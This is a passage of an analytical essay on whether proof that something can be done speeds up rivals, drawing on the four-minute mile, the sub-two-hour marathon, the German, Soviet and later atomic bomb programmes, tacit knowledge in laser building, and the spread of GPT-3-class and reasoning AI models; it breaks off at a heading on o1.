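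He had reason to worry. Landy had run 4:02.1 in December 1952. Santee ran 4:02.4 in June 1953, and later that month Bannister ran 4:02.0 in a paced trial that British officials refused to recognise as a genuine race. Three men on three continents were within two and a half seconds of four minutes, and all were openly trying to get there. According to The Christian Science Monitor, elite runners and track experts generally expected one of them to succeed.

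Bannister's memoir is imperfect evidence of what people thought at the time, because he turned out to be right, but his preparations support his account. From December 1953 he and his training partners ran ten quarter-miles a session, at first in 63 seconds each, aiming for 60, which is four-minute pace. They got stuck at 61, went climbing in Scotland for three days, and came back able to run 59.

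Landy's case is harder to interpret. By April 1954 he had won six races in under 4:03 over two Australian seasons, but much harder training in the second had improved his best time by only a tenth of a second. After a race that February he said that the barrier was like a brick wall and that he would not try again. Yet he was already planning a summer in Scandinavia, where he could expect excellent tracks, warm weather and pacemakers. He ran four seconds faster there, which is the best single piece of evidence for a belief effect because his best time had barely changed for so long. But the improvement coincided with all those practical advantages, and he would have gone to Scandinavia whatever happened in Oxford.

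Bannister sometimes gave psychology a larger role. In a 2004 introduction to *The First Four Minutes* (1955), he wrote that people had believed the barrier insurmountable. The same year, he told The Christian Science Monitor that fear of pain and of the unknown might have kept others from breaking it. In an interview for *Roger's four minutes to immortality* (Wilson, 2012), he said that four minutes was no physical barrier but "had become a psychological barrier". He made these remarks half a century after the race, but they need not contradict the memoir. A runner can be sure that somebody will run a four-minute mile and still lose his nerve on the last lap. News of another man's success might steady him a little, but he would already have believed it was possible.

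He would not have learned much about the method either, because none of it was new. Bannister thought an attempt needed a good track, still air, warm weather and an even pace, and two friends, Chataway and Chris Brasher, set the pace for him in Oxford. The Swedes had taken turns as pacemakers during the war, and Sydney Wooderson had set the 1937 record in a specially arranged race with other runners placed ahead of him.

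### The two-hour marathon

Running a marathon in under two hours had a similar reputation, though opinion about it was more divided. In 2011 François Péronnet of the University of Montreal projected that someone would do it in 2028. Two years later Robert Johnson of the running website LetsRun predicted it would not happen in his lifetime.

On 12 October 2019 Eliud Kipchoge of Kenya ran the marathon distance in 1:59:40 at a staged event in Vienna, where he was the only competitor. Men's Fitness' *Marathon world record* (2026) describes 41 pacemakers rotating in and out, a car projecting a laser line onto the road to mark the pace, and drinks handed up from a bicycle. The rules did not allow any of this, so the run did not count as an official record. Kipchoge also wore a pair of the new "super shoes", which return more of a runner's energy with each stride. Nike had introduced shoes with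 carbon-fibre plates in 2016, other manufacturers followed, and most road-running records improved over the next few years.

Kipchoge had shown that a person could run the marathon distance in under two hours, and anyone could watch how he did it. But six and a half years passed before anyone did it in an official race. A rival in 2019 could learn from Vienna that it was possible with 41 pacemakers and a laser, but not whether it was possible without them. The shoes were the part of his method that other runners could use in a race, and they would have spread even if he had not broken two hours.

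At the London Marathon on 26 April 2026, Sabastian Sawe of Kenya won in 1:59:30. Yomif Kejelcha of Ethiopia, in his first marathon, finished in 1:59:41, and Jacob Kiplimo of Uganda ran 2:00:28, also inside the previous record of 2:00:35. Kejelcha finished 11 seconds after Sawe, too soon for news of Sawe's success to have helped him. The two men ran in the same weather, and NDTV's *Sebastian Sawe's 1:59:30 Masterclass* (2026) reports that they wore the same new model of Adidas shoe, which weighs less than 100 grams. They also had each other to race against. At 30 kilometres the leaders were on course for about 2:01. The pace then rose sharply, and only these two could hold it. Sawe ran the second half of the race in 59:01.

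Sawe's own beliefs are hard to establish, even from interviews he gave at the time. NDTV reports that he went into the race thinking he could break two hours, but Magness, in *The Belief Effect...Actually*, quotes him as saying "I didn't believe, but I was well prepared".

Sawe's record still stood in early December 2026. The men's winner in Berlin that September ran 2:02:50, according to International Business Times' *Tigst Assefa Wins Berlin Marathon in Third-Fastest Time Ever* (2026), and the winner in Valencia on 6 December ran 2:03:11. These times are only weak evidence that the breakthrough failed to inspire anyone. Injury kept Sawe out of Berlin, and El Español's *Tesfaye Deriba y Agnes Ngetich dan la sorpresa y ganan un Maratón* (2026) reports that Kejelcha missed Valencia because he was also injured, and that it rained there.

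### Where belief may still have mattered

Magness rejects the story of a sudden flood of sub-four-minute miles but argues for a more limited effect. Three of the first five men to break four minutes were British and shared a coach, Franz Stampfl, and one of them, Chataway, had been Bannister's pacemaker. The psychologist Albert Bandura found that people gain confidence when they watch someone they consider similar to themselves succeed. A training partner who has kept up with Bannister all winter has better reason than a stranger to think he can break four minutes too.

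But the members of such a group share much more than confidence. Stampfl's runners had the same training and could learn from one another the tacit knowledge of pace and preparation. Chataway and Hewson also broke four minutes in the same race, behind a faster man. Belief may have helped them, but the results would look the same if it had not.

Some experimental evidence suggests that belief can affect performance. Magness describes a study in which researchers deceived cyclists by having them race an on-screen figure set 2 per cent faster than their personal best. The cyclists beat their bests, but their performance collapsed when the researchers raised the margin to 5 per cent. Hägg's record was 0.6 per cent slower than four minutes, so an effect of this kind could have decided a single race in 1954, but it could hardly have held back a generation of runners for nine years.

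News of Bannister's run may have had more influence on people who were not yet competing. Bannister received a letter from a man in Lancashire who had been 25 in 1954, with no sporting ability that he knew of. The man had joined a running club after seeing the race in a cinema newsreel, and he was still running at seventy. Newcomers like him do not appear in lists of record-breakers, but over many years they enlarge the pool from which record-breakers come.

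The men who do appear in the lists were nearly all chasing the record already, and most of them expected somebody to get it. The models of research races also predict that news of a success will change little for competitors in that position, so the mile is consistent with the models but is a weak test of them. It counts against the idea that an existence proof transforms rivals who are close behind. We can't learn from it how a rival would respond if it had given up or had never thought the attempt worth funding.

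## The atomic bomb

The German physicists who worked on uranium during the Second World War had stopped expecting an atomic bomb before the war ended, whereas the milers of 1954 were close to the four-minute mile and expected somebody to run it. In June 1942 the physicists told Albert Speer, the armaments minister, that they would need at least three to five years to build a bomb with the resources at hand. When the United States destroyed Hiroshima on 6 August 1945, the British were holding ten German scientists, nine from the uranium project, at Farm Hall, a country house near Cambridge, and secretly recording their conversations. Few other records show so directly how people who had given up on a capability reacted to the news that somebody else had it.

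### The news at Farm Hall

Otto Hahn, the chemist who had discovered nuclear fission, heard about the bomb first and told the others at dinner. Werner Heisenberg, the project's leading scientist, said he did not believe a word of it, according to the *Transcript of Surreptitiously Taped Conversations among German Nuclear Physicists at Farm Hall* in GHDI, an online archive of German historical documents. Hahn said he had thought it would take another twenty years. Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker doubted that the weapon had anything to do with uranium. He also considered what a real bomb would mean for a rival, reasoning that if the Allies knew it was easy to make, they must know that the Germans would soon find out how to make one too.

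The BBC's official announcement at nine o'clock ended the physicists' disbelief. It also gave them an idea of how much money and labour the Americans had spent, which they used to start working out the method. Paul Harteck, a physical chemist, suggested mass spectrographs, instruments that sort atoms by weight in a magnetic field. A hundred thousand of them, each producing a milligram a day, would yield 100 grams a day, or about 36 kilograms a year. Karl Wirtz thought the Americans had more likely used diffusion, in which a gas seeps through a barrier and the lighter molecules pass slightly more often.

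The Americans had built enormous plants of both kinds at Oak Ridge, Tennessee (Popp, de Klerk and Reed, 2026, *How Realistic Was the Threat of “Hitler’s Atomic Bomb”?*). The men at Farm Hall were familiar with both principles, but they learned from the announcement that somebody had applied such methods on a scale they had ruled out for themselves. Harteck remarked that Germany could never have employed 56,000 workmen on the task.

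### Heisenberg's two estimates

A bomb needs a critical mass, the smallest amount of material in which a chain reaction can keep itself going. A uranium bomb uses the isotope uranium-235, which makes up only 0.7 per cent of natural uranium and is very hard to separate from the rest. A country that thinks it needs tons of uranium-235 will probably not try to build a bomb, but it might if it thinks a few kilograms are enough.

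At dinner Heisenberg said that the Americans could perhaps have ten tons of enriched uranium, but not ten tons of pure uranium-235. Hahn asked why he used to say that 50 kilograms would be enough. Heisenberg answered that he could not tell whether the figure was 50, 500 or 5,000. Later that night he admitted to Hahn that he had never calculated the amount, because he had never believed that anyone could obtain the pure isotope.

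Heisenberg then tried to work it out aloud. Each fission releases about two neutrons, which cause two more fissions, so about 80 doublings are enough to split the 10²⁴ or so atoms in a kilogram. He assumed that a neutron travels about 6 centimetres between fissions and treated the 80 generations as 80 steps in random directions. A random walk of 80 steps typically ends about √80, or nine, steps from where it began, which gave him a radius of 54 centimetres. He put the weight at about a ton. Bernstein and Cassidy (1995) point out in *Bomb Apologetics* that a sphere of that size would weigh 13 tons, three tons more than any bomber of the war could carry.

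The arithmetic slip mattered less than Heisenberg's mistaken assumption that the lump must be large enough to contain a neutron's descendants through all 80 generations. Most of them can escape and the chain reaction will still grow, as long as each generation is larger than the one before. Neutrons arise throughout a sphere's volume and leave through its surface, so a larger sphere loses a smaller share of them. At the critical radius, production just balances loss.

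Heisenberg set this out correctly in a lecture to his fellow internees on 14 August, eight days after Hiroshima. If D measures how quickly neutrons spread through the uranium and v how quickly they multiply, then the critical radius inside a thick tamper, a casing that reflects neutrons back, is

R = (π/2) × √(D/v)

Heisenberg's new radius, with a tamper, was 6.2 centimetres, according to Meyer and Schwarz (2015), in *The Theory of Nuclear Explosives That Heisenberg Did not Present*. That is about 19 kilograms of uranium, less than a six-hundredth of the mass his first radius implied. Without the tamper, the radius would be twice as large and the mass eight times as large. The accepted critical mass today, without a tamper, is about 45 kilograms. Heisenberg was still uncertain because he did not know how readily fast neutrons split uranium-235 and could estimate this only within a fivefold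 range.

Heisenberg learned one fact about physics directly from the news: the critical mass could not be 13 tons, because an aeroplane had carried the bomb. The news also gave him a reason to do the calculation. He already had the theory. McCauley (2024), in *Heisenberg's 1939 reactor theory, Serber's 1943 Los Alamos Primer*, found that the formula in Heisenberg's lecture is identical to one he had derived for a reactor in 1939. He had known the mathematics for almost six years when he applied it to a bomb, within about a week of learning that one existed.

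This is good evidence that an existence proof can redirect a capable person's attention. It is weaker evidence that the proof alone was enough, because Heisenberg also knew that the bomb contained uranium and had a week of newspapers, which the internees read avidly. Giving a correct lecture was also still very far from building a bomb. Germany had separated no useful quantity of uranium-235 and had no working reactor in which to make plutonium, the other bomb material.

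### What historians dispute

Historians disagree about whether Heisenberg's first estimate on 6 August was what he had believed during the war. Bernstein and Cassidy find no convincing evidence that he had ever done the calculation properly before then. Meyer and Schwarz think he had long known that the amount needed was in kilograms. A report to German Army Ordnance in early 1942 gave a range of 10 to 100 kilograms, and the inventor Manfred von Ardenne recalled Heisenberg telling him that a few kilograms would be enough. On their account, Heisenberg inflated his figures at Farm Hall in case the British were listening, because he hoped to bargain with German knowledge. They think he used the random walk to give Hahn a simple picture.

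The evidence only weakly supports that explanation. A month earlier, Heisenberg had laughed at the idea of hidden microphones, saying that the British did not know the real Gestapo methods. Nobody has established who supplied the army's figure, although Meyer and Schwarz follow the historian Mark Walker in crediting Heisenberg. The simplest explanation may be that somebody in the project had a roughly correct number but nobody, including Heisenberg, had made much use of it.

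The physicist Amand Lucas, writing in Europhysics News (2007) and following the historian Paul Lawrence Rose, argued that a wrong estimate of the critical mass held the Germans back, though this is disputed. On this view, opposite errors early in the war discouraged the Germans and encouraged the British. Heisenberg's estimate was far too high. Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, refugee physicists in Birmingham, used the right method in 1940 but optimistic data, and arrived at about a pound, roughly a hundredth of the accepted figure. Their estimate led the British government to give the subject urgent priority, and the American project owed a good deal to the British work. If Lucas is right, a partly mistaken belief that a bomb was feasible did much to start the Allied project.

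Other accounts give estimates of this kind a smaller role. In *Werner Heisenberg and the German Uranium Project*, Gottstein (2016) argues that Heisenberg deliberately avoided calculating a precise value and was relieved when the government dropped the matter. Popp and colleagues argue that Germany never started a bomb programme that could have failed. Nobody gave the German authorities a paper like Frisch and Peierls's on which to base a decision, and Germany spent about 10 million marks on nuclear research, compared with 2 billion on the V-2 rocket.

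The transcripts will probably not settle this. Physics Today's *The elusive truth of Farm Hall* (2022) explains that the British kept only the passages they thought important, mostly in English translation, and reused the recording discs. The speakers also contradicted themselves. On the same night, Heisenberg recalled saying with complete conviction that the Americans could not have a bomb to drop on Dresden. The next day, he recalled telling an SS official in July 1944 that an American bomb was absolutely possible.

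It is fairly clear that most of the German physicists accepted that a bomb was possible in principle. Heisenberg had written in his report of 1939–40 that nearly pure uranium-235 would make an explosive many times stronger than any other. But they did not believe Germany could make a bomb during the war, and they were probably right that it could not make a uranium one. Popp and colleagues calculate that a uranium bomb was beyond Germany's means, but that a few plutonium bombs might just have been possible if a determined project had begun by about the middle of 1940. News of an American success in 1943 would therefore have come too late to help.

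### What the Soviet Union knew before Hiroshima

On the night of 6 August Wirtz and von Weizsäcker agreed that the Russians would need at least ten years to build a bomb. Heisenberg was less sure. He told Hahn that the Soviet Union had good physicists and that the whole difficulty lay in separating isotopes. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb on 29 August 1949, four years and three weeks after Hiroshima.

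Soviet physicists had begun to suspect an American project much earlier. In 1940 Georgy Flerov had helped discover that uranium nuclei sometimes split without a neutron striking them. In early 1942, while an air force lieutenant, he looked through foreign journals in a library at Voronezh and found no replies to his discovery and nothing new about fission from the leading American and British physicists. In April he wrote to Stalin that the silence showed secret work was under way.

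The last American wartime paper on fission came out in June 1940. Flerov took the silence that followed as a sign that the scientists had been told to stop publishing. His reasoning was sound, because scientists who have been publishing every few weeks do not all lose interest at once. Some models of research races treat a competitor's silence the opposite way, as a reason for a lab to be less confident.

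Allied scientists applied the same reasoning in reverse to Germany, where physicists published about 500 papers on nuclear physics and cosmic rays during the war. Peierls read several years of these papers and was reassured, because a country with an urgent bomb project would be unlikely to leave its best physicists so much time for other work. Popp and colleagues also quote Robert Oppenheimer, the head of the American bomb laboratory at Los Alamos, warning in March 1944 that one such paper might be a deliberate deception. But the Allies were right that Germany's openness about other research indicated the absence of a bomb project, just as secrecy about the method had revealed the American one.

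Stalin had other sources besides Flerov's letter. In the autumn of 1941, Soviet intelligence had obtained the conclusions of the British MAUD committee, which had judged a bomb feasible. The Soviet government restarted work on uranium in September 1942 and put the physicist Igor Kurchatov in charge the following spring. After reading the British material in March 1943, Kurchatov reported that it let Soviet scientists skip many laborious stages and showed them new routes, including the possibility of making a bomb from an element produced in a reactor.

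For more than two years before Hiroshima, Soviet leaders had better evidence that a bomb was feasible than a bare announcement would have given them, but they kept the project small. David Holloway's *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994) describes Kurchatov complaining in September 1944 that the work had far too little support, particularly in the supply of uranium. An appeal to Stalin in May 1945, after Germany's surrender, brought no visible result.

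### From Hiroshima to the Soviet test

On 20 August 1945, two weeks after Hiroshima, Stalin's government placed the Soviet bomb project under a special committee with nearly unlimited claims on labour and materials, led by Lavrenty Beria, the head of the secret police. Kurchatov and the spies' informants had thought for years that a bomb was possible. But Stalin and Beria distrusted both their scientists and their spies, and suspected that the intelligence might be a trick to make them waste money. The destruction of Hiroshima removed that suspicion. It also showed how much the weapon was worth to a country that expected to face the United States across a divided Europe.

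The end of the war explains only part of the timing of the Soviet program's expansion. A country fighting for its survival had few factories to spare, but Kurchatov's appeal in May achieved little even though Germany had already been defeated. Much of the timing was therefore due to Hiroshima. The speed of what followed was less so, because it depended on several other things.

Espionage was the Soviet Union's most famous source of information about the American bomb. Haynes, Klehr and Vassiliev estimate in *Spies* (2009) that about 10,000 pages of technical material from the American project reached Moscow. Two physicists at Los Alamos, Klaus Fuchs and Ted Hall, separately described the plutonium bomb that the Americans later dropped on Nagasaki. In this bomb, explosives squeezed a ball of plutonium from all sides until it became critical. Because the two accounts agreed, Soviet scientists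 could be more confident that neither was planted, and they copied the design for their first test. They had reason to prefer a proven design because they feared for their lives if the test failed.

Holloway estimates that without any intelligence the Soviet Union would have tested a bomb in 1951 or 1952, two or three years later than it did. A 1951 Soviet design, lighter than the copied bomb and about twice as powerful, supports the view that the physicists did not depend on stolen drawings for long. But the estimate is a historian's judgement about events that never happened, and it covers the effect of everything the spies sent, including the early news that the bomb was feasible.

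The Soviet Union was shorter of uranium than of physicists. The Americans and British had bought up most of the world's rich ore, and in 1945 the Soviets had hardly begun to mine their own. Soviet teams searching Germany that year found more than 100 tonnes of uranium oxide, which Kurchatov later said had saved about a year in building the first reactor. The shortage made the stolen design more valuable, because a plutonium bomb needed only about 6 kilograms of fissile material, roughly a tenth of what the simpler uranium bomb used, and a reactor could make plutonium from ordinary uranium without isotope separation.

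The Soviet Union knew the bomb would work and had the American design, but it went from first reactor to first bomb test no faster than the United States had. The Americans achieved their first chain reaction on 2 December 1942 and exploded their first bomb on 16 July 1945, two years and seven months later. The first Soviet reactor started on 25 December 1946, and the first Soviet test followed two years and eight months later.

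The information may still have been valuable, because the Soviet Union had lost a large part of its industry in the war and might have taken much longer without it. But the comparison suggests that the speed of the project in those years depended mainly on mines, reactors and chemical plants. Soviet scientists had the essentials of the bomb design in 1945 but did not have enough plutonium for a bomb until the summer of 1949. Political priority could speed up construction, though the prisoners who did much of the work suffered terribly as a result. The news from Hiroshima could speed it up only by persuading Stalin to grant that priority.

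### The Smyth Report

Within a week of the bombing of Hiroshima, the US Army published a general account of how it had made the bomb. *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, by the Princeton physicist Henry DeWolf Smyth, covers subjects from the basic physics to the production plants. Its fourth chapter describes how researchers tested graphite's ability to slow neutrons, using a column three feet square and eight feet long with detectors inside. The report leaves out almost everything about the design of the bombs.

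General Leslie Groves, who commanded the project, had several reasons to publish an official account. Tens of thousands of former employees were about to go home and talk, reporters were already asking questions, and the account would show all of them what could be discussed publicly. Many officials also thought that citizens of a democracy needed to know what their government had built.

One of the army's rules allowed the report to include a fact if competent scientists could deduce it from what they already knew and the knowledge that the project had succeeded. On this reasoning, the army could no longer keep such facts secret. Groves wanted to protect the rest, meaning the dimensions, materials and procedures that had taken years of trial and error to work out.

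His critics thought he was protecting the wrong things. They argued that a competent rival would eventually work out the details but might spend years on approaches that could not work, and that the report showed which ones to skip. The historian Michael Gordin, in *Red Cloud at Dawn* (2009), judges the critics more right than wrong. The report disclosed the size of the effort and several routes that had succeeded, and its omission of others suggested that those had not. The Soviet government printed about 30,000 copies of a Russian translation. Gordin describes engineers using the report as a guide to isotope separation, a checklist of problems and a textbook.

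The Smyth Report's most distinctive use may have been as a textbook. Kurchatov could show the spies' reports to very few people, and had to pass off some of what he learned as his own ideas. Anyone could read the Smyth Report, so the programme could use it to train the thousands of engineers it drafted after August 1945. The Soviet Union used the report's outline and the spies' details for different purposes, so it is hard to say which saved more time.

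One deletion backfired, as Bostrom's remarks on concealment would predict. The first printing mentioned that fission products could poison a reactor by absorbing so many neutrons that the reaction stops. This poisoning had briefly shut down the first large American plutonium reactor in September 1944. The later commercial edition omitted the remark. Soviet readers compared the two versions and could infer that the Americans considered the problem important.

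A rival that follows the leader's outline avoids the leader's dead ends but can also repeat its mistakes. Groves stopped work on centrifuges, which separate isotopes by spinning them, in late 1943, and the American success gave rivals no reason to try them. Centrifuges are now the most economical way to enrich uranium.

### The news reaches Washington

The Soviet test then gave the leader, the United States, new information about its rival. An American aircraft collected radioactive dust over the North Pacific on 3 September 1949, and President Truman announced the explosion on 23 September. The Central Intelligence Agency had estimated in a report dated 20 September that the Soviet Union might have a bomb by mid-1950 at the earliest and would most probably have one by mid-1953.

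American estimates of how soon another country could build a bomb had varied widely. Groves had spoken of up to twenty years, because he thought the Soviet Union lacked both uranium and industrial skill. Vannevar Bush and James Conant, the scientists who oversaw the wartime research, had written in 1944 that any country with good technical resources could catch up in three or four years. They came close to the right answer by considering how long a competent country would need once the principles were known. Groves had focused on the Soviet Union's shortages, and he did not know about the spies or the uranium from Germany.

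American officials already knew that atomic bombs were feasible, but the Soviet test showed them that their monopoly had ended early, and this was enough to change what the United States built next. In October 1949 a committee of scientific advisers led by Oppenheimer recommended against an all-out effort to develop the hydrogen bomb, a far more powerful weapon based on fusion. Truman overruled the committee on 31 January 1950, within days of Fuchs's confession to spying.

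At that point no one knew how to make a hydrogen bomb. The design then under study would not have worked, and Stanislaw Ulam and Edward Teller found a workable one only in early 1951. The first test followed in November 1952. The news supplied no evidence that a hydrogen bomb was feasible, but the fear of losing its lead was enough to make the United States increase its effort while feasibility was still in serious doubt. Someone who looked only at the surge of American work after September 1949 might easily mistake it for the effect of an existence proof.

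### Later bomb programmes

The sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi observed in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995) that later nuclear weapons programmes have generally taken longer than the American one, although the Americans began without knowing that a bomb was possible. They argued that if this knowledge were most of what a country needs, those that began after 1945 should have been quicker. The table shows how long each of the first five nuclear powers took from committing to a bomb, or to a full-scale programme, to its first test.

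| Country | Commitment | First test | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | August 1942 | July 1945 | 2.9 |
| Soviet Union | August 1945 | August 1949 | 4.0 |
| Britain | January 1947 | October 1952 | 5.7 |
| France | December 1954 | February 1960 | 5.1 |
| China | January 1955 | October 1964 | 9.8 |

Start dates are partly a matter of choice, because each of these countries had done relevant research before its commitment, including three years of American and British work before August 1942. But shifting the start dates by a year or so would not reverse the pattern.

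Britain took almost twice as long as the United States to build an atomic bomb, even though its scientists already knew that one could work and knew the outline and much of the detail of the American design. William Penney, who led the British design work, and several of his colleagues had worked at Los Alamos, and they wrote down what they remembered of the American weapon.

MacKenzie and Spinardi attributed much of the difficulty to tacit knowledge. The American weapons designers they interviewed said their work depended on judgement that newcomers needed years to learn from older colleagues. Computer programs could not model every process in an explosion, so a designer had to know which discrepancies mattered and how far a new device could depart from one that had worked. MacKenzie and Spinardi concluded that if countries stopped designing and testing these weapons for long enough, the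 skill might die out with its holders, and a country that wanted a bomb would have to partly reinvent it.

Shortages of money and materials explain at least some of the delay. The United States spent about $2 billion on its wartime bomb project, which employed 125,000 people at its peak. Britain was nearly bankrupt in 1947 and had to build its own reactors before it had any plutonium, and China was far poorer. Both countries might have been slow even with the expertise of the entire Los Alamos staff.

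An American experiment supports the idea that design was not the main obstacle. In 1964 the weapons laboratory at Livermore, California, asked physicists with new doctorates and no weapons experience to design a bomb from public information. Within about three years the team, never more than three people, had produced a plausible design for an implosion bomb, the harder of the two wartime types. However, they worked only on paper. When they wanted an experiment, they described it and experienced weapons scientists told them the probable result. They therefore never had to cast explosives or machine plutonium, work that requires much tacit knowledge.

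Nuclear weapons projects that began after 1970 were slower and failed more often than earlier ones, even though far more had been published about the weapons by then and no one could doubt that they worked. *Botching the Bomb* (2012), by the political scientist Jacques Hymans, counts seven countries that launched serious projects before 1970. All of them succeeded, in about seven years on average. Of the ten that began later, only three succeeded, and they took about 17 years. Hymans blames bad management, particularly rulers who interfered with their scientists. Export controls and diplomatic pressure must also have slowed some of these projects.

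These figures are strong evidence against the claim that an existence proof makes followers fast, but much weaker evidence on whether it makes them start, because every interval is measured from the moment a government committed itself. None of the six countries that followed the United States before 1970 made a full commitment until Hiroshima had shown that the investment could produce a working bomb. The news may have influenced ministers' decisions to spend the money much more than it helped the laboratory work that followed.

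### Lasers that would not work from the page

Bombs are a poor test of tacit knowledge because many other things can delay them. The sociologist Harry Collins found a cleaner test in *The TEA Set* (1974), a study of laboratories trying to build a new kind of laser. The transversely excited atmospheric (TEA) laser sends an electric discharge across a tube of carbon dioxide mixture at atmospheric pressure. A Canadian defence laboratory had one working in 1968 and announced it in early 1970. It was fairly cheap, its builders published articles about it, and many physicists wanted one.

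Collins visited laboratories in Britain and North America and asked how each had learned to build the laser. None had succeeded with written sources alone, or with help from a go-between who knew about the laser but had never built one. Those that succeeded had been in contact with someone who had a working laser, often through visits, telephone calls or staff exchanges, though such contact was not always enough.

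Some people had the missing knowledge without being aware of it. One wire between the laser's capacitor, which stores the charge, and its electrodes had to be short, because a long one slowed the discharge. Early builders who copied the layout of a working laser got the length right without realising that it mattered. People who worked from a circuit diagram often got it wrong, because the diagram doesn't show how long the wire should be.

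All these physicists knew that the laser worked, and most knew a colleague who had one. Their confidence kept them trying but did not help them find what was wrong. However, the study covers a short period and a modest number of laboratories, and some of the competitors were reluctant to tell each other everything. It shows how hard the first copies were to make from papers, but not that a richer or more determined laboratory could never have rediscovered the trick for itself. Soviet scientists did so on a large scale with the bomb. They had thousands of pages of documents but no working contact with Los Alamos, and they made the design work by repeating many of the measurements and building up the skills themselves.

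Collins later studied a case in which physicists both doubted a result and lacked the skill to reproduce it. Around 1980, physicists in Moscow reported that sapphire crystals could vibrate for an unusually long time after being struck. Western groups failed to reproduce the measurements for about twenty years, and some wondered whether the results were right. A group in Glasgow obtained similar values in 1999, after one of the Moscow physicists had come to work with them. In *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire* (2001), Collins suggested that experimenters should publish how long a result took them, along with the result and the method. A physicist who has failed for a month may give up if everyone assumes the measurement is easy, but carry on after learning that the first people to make it needed much longer.

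## GPT-3 and the o1 reasoning model

AI developers can catch up with a rival much faster than the nuclear powers did, because they don't need uranium mines and can download much of the necessary skill as software. OpenAI demonstrated a new kind of ability with GPT-3 in May 2020 and another with o1 in September 2024, and rivals later matched both. Both were advances in general ability, and OpenAI did not present either as crossing a capability threshold. OpenAI explained how it had built GPT-3 but kept most of o1's method secret, so comparing the two helps to separate the effect of knowing that something works from the effect of knowing how to build it.

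### What the GPT-3 paper revealed

GPT-3 is a language model, a program trained to predict the next word of a text. It has 175 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training, more than a hundred times as many as OpenAI's previous model, GPT-2. "Language Models are Few-Shot Learners", the 2020 paper that introduced GPT-3, reported that it could translate, answer questions or do simple arithmetic after seeing a few examples in its instructions, with no further training. The paper also compared eight sizes of the model and found that ability rose fairly steadily with size. Another OpenAI paper, from January 2020, had measured how predictably a language model's errors fall as its size, data and computing power grow.

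Rivals could therefore learn that very large language models were useful and that making them even larger would probably be worthwhile. They also learned much of the method, because the paper described the training data and the design, which was close to GPT-2's. OpenAI withheld the trained model and the software that had spread the training over thousands of chips. Some researchers who worried about AI risk thought it had guarded the wrong thing, because the paper did the damage by showing everyone with enough money what to spend it on. General Groves's critics had taken a similar view of the Smyth Report.

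### How comparable models spread

Ben Cottier traced what happened next in *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, a 2022 Rethink Priorities study of nine models. Seven were in GPT-3's class, which Cottier defined as text predictors trained with at least 10²³ arithmetic operations, and two were weaker. The sample is small, and many of the costs and dates are Cottier's own estimates.

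DeepMind, an AI company owned by Google's parent, finished training Gopher, a better model than GPT-3, in December 2020, seven months after the GPT-3 paper. The first successful deliberate copy of GPT-3 was Meta's OPT-175B, in May 2022, 23 months after the paper.

These follow times depend heavily on which dates one chooses. DeepMind did not publish Gopher until December 2021, 19 months after the GPT-3 paper. OpenAI had probably finished training GPT-3 in October 2019, 14 months before DeepMind finished training Gopher. The seven-month figure measures the time from the GPT-3 paper's publication to the end of Gopher's training. It is the right figure for judging DeepMind's reaction to the paper, provided that DeepMind had not already heard about GPT-3 informally.

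Meta's 23 months are an even poorer guide to how long the work took. More than 16 of them passed before the project began. It then lasted 78 days, 33 of them spent on training, and Meta published about four months later. By then, costs had fallen considerably. Cottier estimates that the final training run cost about $12 million for GPT-3 and $1.7 million for OPT-175B. Including experiments and failures, the estimates rise to $49 million and $6 million. Newer chips, up to six times as efficient, account for much of the difference. OPT-175B also had a smaller core team, with 11 people compared with 25 for GPT-3.

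### Who lacked belief and who lacked money

Rethink Priorities found that access to computing power was the biggest obstacle for most would-be followers, ahead of expertise, though more of one could partly make up for less of the other. In a typical project, computing cost about 16 times as much as salaries. A developer with about $10 million for computing had room for mistakes and needed roughly four people with a combined two years' full-time experience of large models. A developer with $2 million would have needed staff and hardware that only the top three to seven laboratories had. EleutherAI, an independent research collective, tried to replicate GPT-3 with free computing power from a cloud company but ended up with a model of 20 billion parameters. Cottier was 85 per cent confident that no university, very small company or independent group had publicly built a GPT-3-class model by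 itself in the two years after the paper.

By contrast, leading laboratories such as DeepMind and Google already had the chips, engineers and data. Cottier judges that they had not realised how useful models like GPT-3 were, or how predictable the benefits of scale were. If that is right, GPT-3 made such models seem more feasible to rivals that could act at once, and an existence proof should matter most to rivals in that position.

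Cottier's best guess is that knowing about GPT-3 sped up both companies' work on large language models by six months, with a 90 per cent range of one to eighteen months. Geoffrey Irving, a safety researcher at DeepMind, told Cottier that colleagues had begun scaling up language models soon after he arrived in October 2019, but that GPT-3 added an organisational push. Gopher's origins therefore predate the news of GPT-3, though that news may have brought the project more people and chips. Cottier could not tell whether the push came from inside knowledge, the GPT-3 paper or the excitement that followed it.

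Cottier also estimated that GPT-3 appeared 11 months earlier than experts would have expected. This figure is a weighted average of three widely differing estimates. One trend in computing power implied that GPT-3 was 25 months early, a more generous reading of the trend implied two months, and an offhand remark by a researcher at another laboratory suggested a year. The two-month estimate would suggest that a rival was about to produce a similar model anyway.

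The study ranks publicity about GPT-3 as the factor that most helped followers, followed by donated computing power and then free software for training large models. OpenAI had written the GPT-3 paper to avoid hype, and publicity peaked later, after OpenAI let outsiders use the model and they began posting their results on Twitter. These posts seem to have persuaded far more people than the tables in the paper that had established the model's ability.

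Nvidia, the chip company, published its free Megatron-LM code in September 2019, eight months before the GPT-3 paper, and Meta later built OPT-175B partly with it. The laser builders Harry Collins studied could get the skill they lacked only from someone with a working laser. In AI, much of the equivalent skill comes as code, although EleutherAI's engineers still found these tools frustrating and slow to adapt.

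### How a reasoning model works

By 2024 several companies could build language models well beyond GPT-3, but these models often failed at problems that need many steps, because they began answering at once. A reasoning model first writes out its working, often at great length, and then answers. The usual way to train one has four steps:

1. The developer takes a strong ordinary language model and collects problems whose answers a computer can check, such as mathematics problems with a known result or programming tasks with tests.
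2. The model attempts each problem several times and writes out its working each time.
3. A program marks the answers, and the training adjusts the model so that working of the kind that led to right answers becomes more likely.
4. The developer repeats this thousands of times.

This is reinforcement learning, in which a system improves by trial and reward. The model doesn't have to be shown how to reason. During training it tends to start working at greater length, checking its steps and abandoning approaches that have failed, because doing so earns more reward.

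### What OpenAI told its rivals about o1

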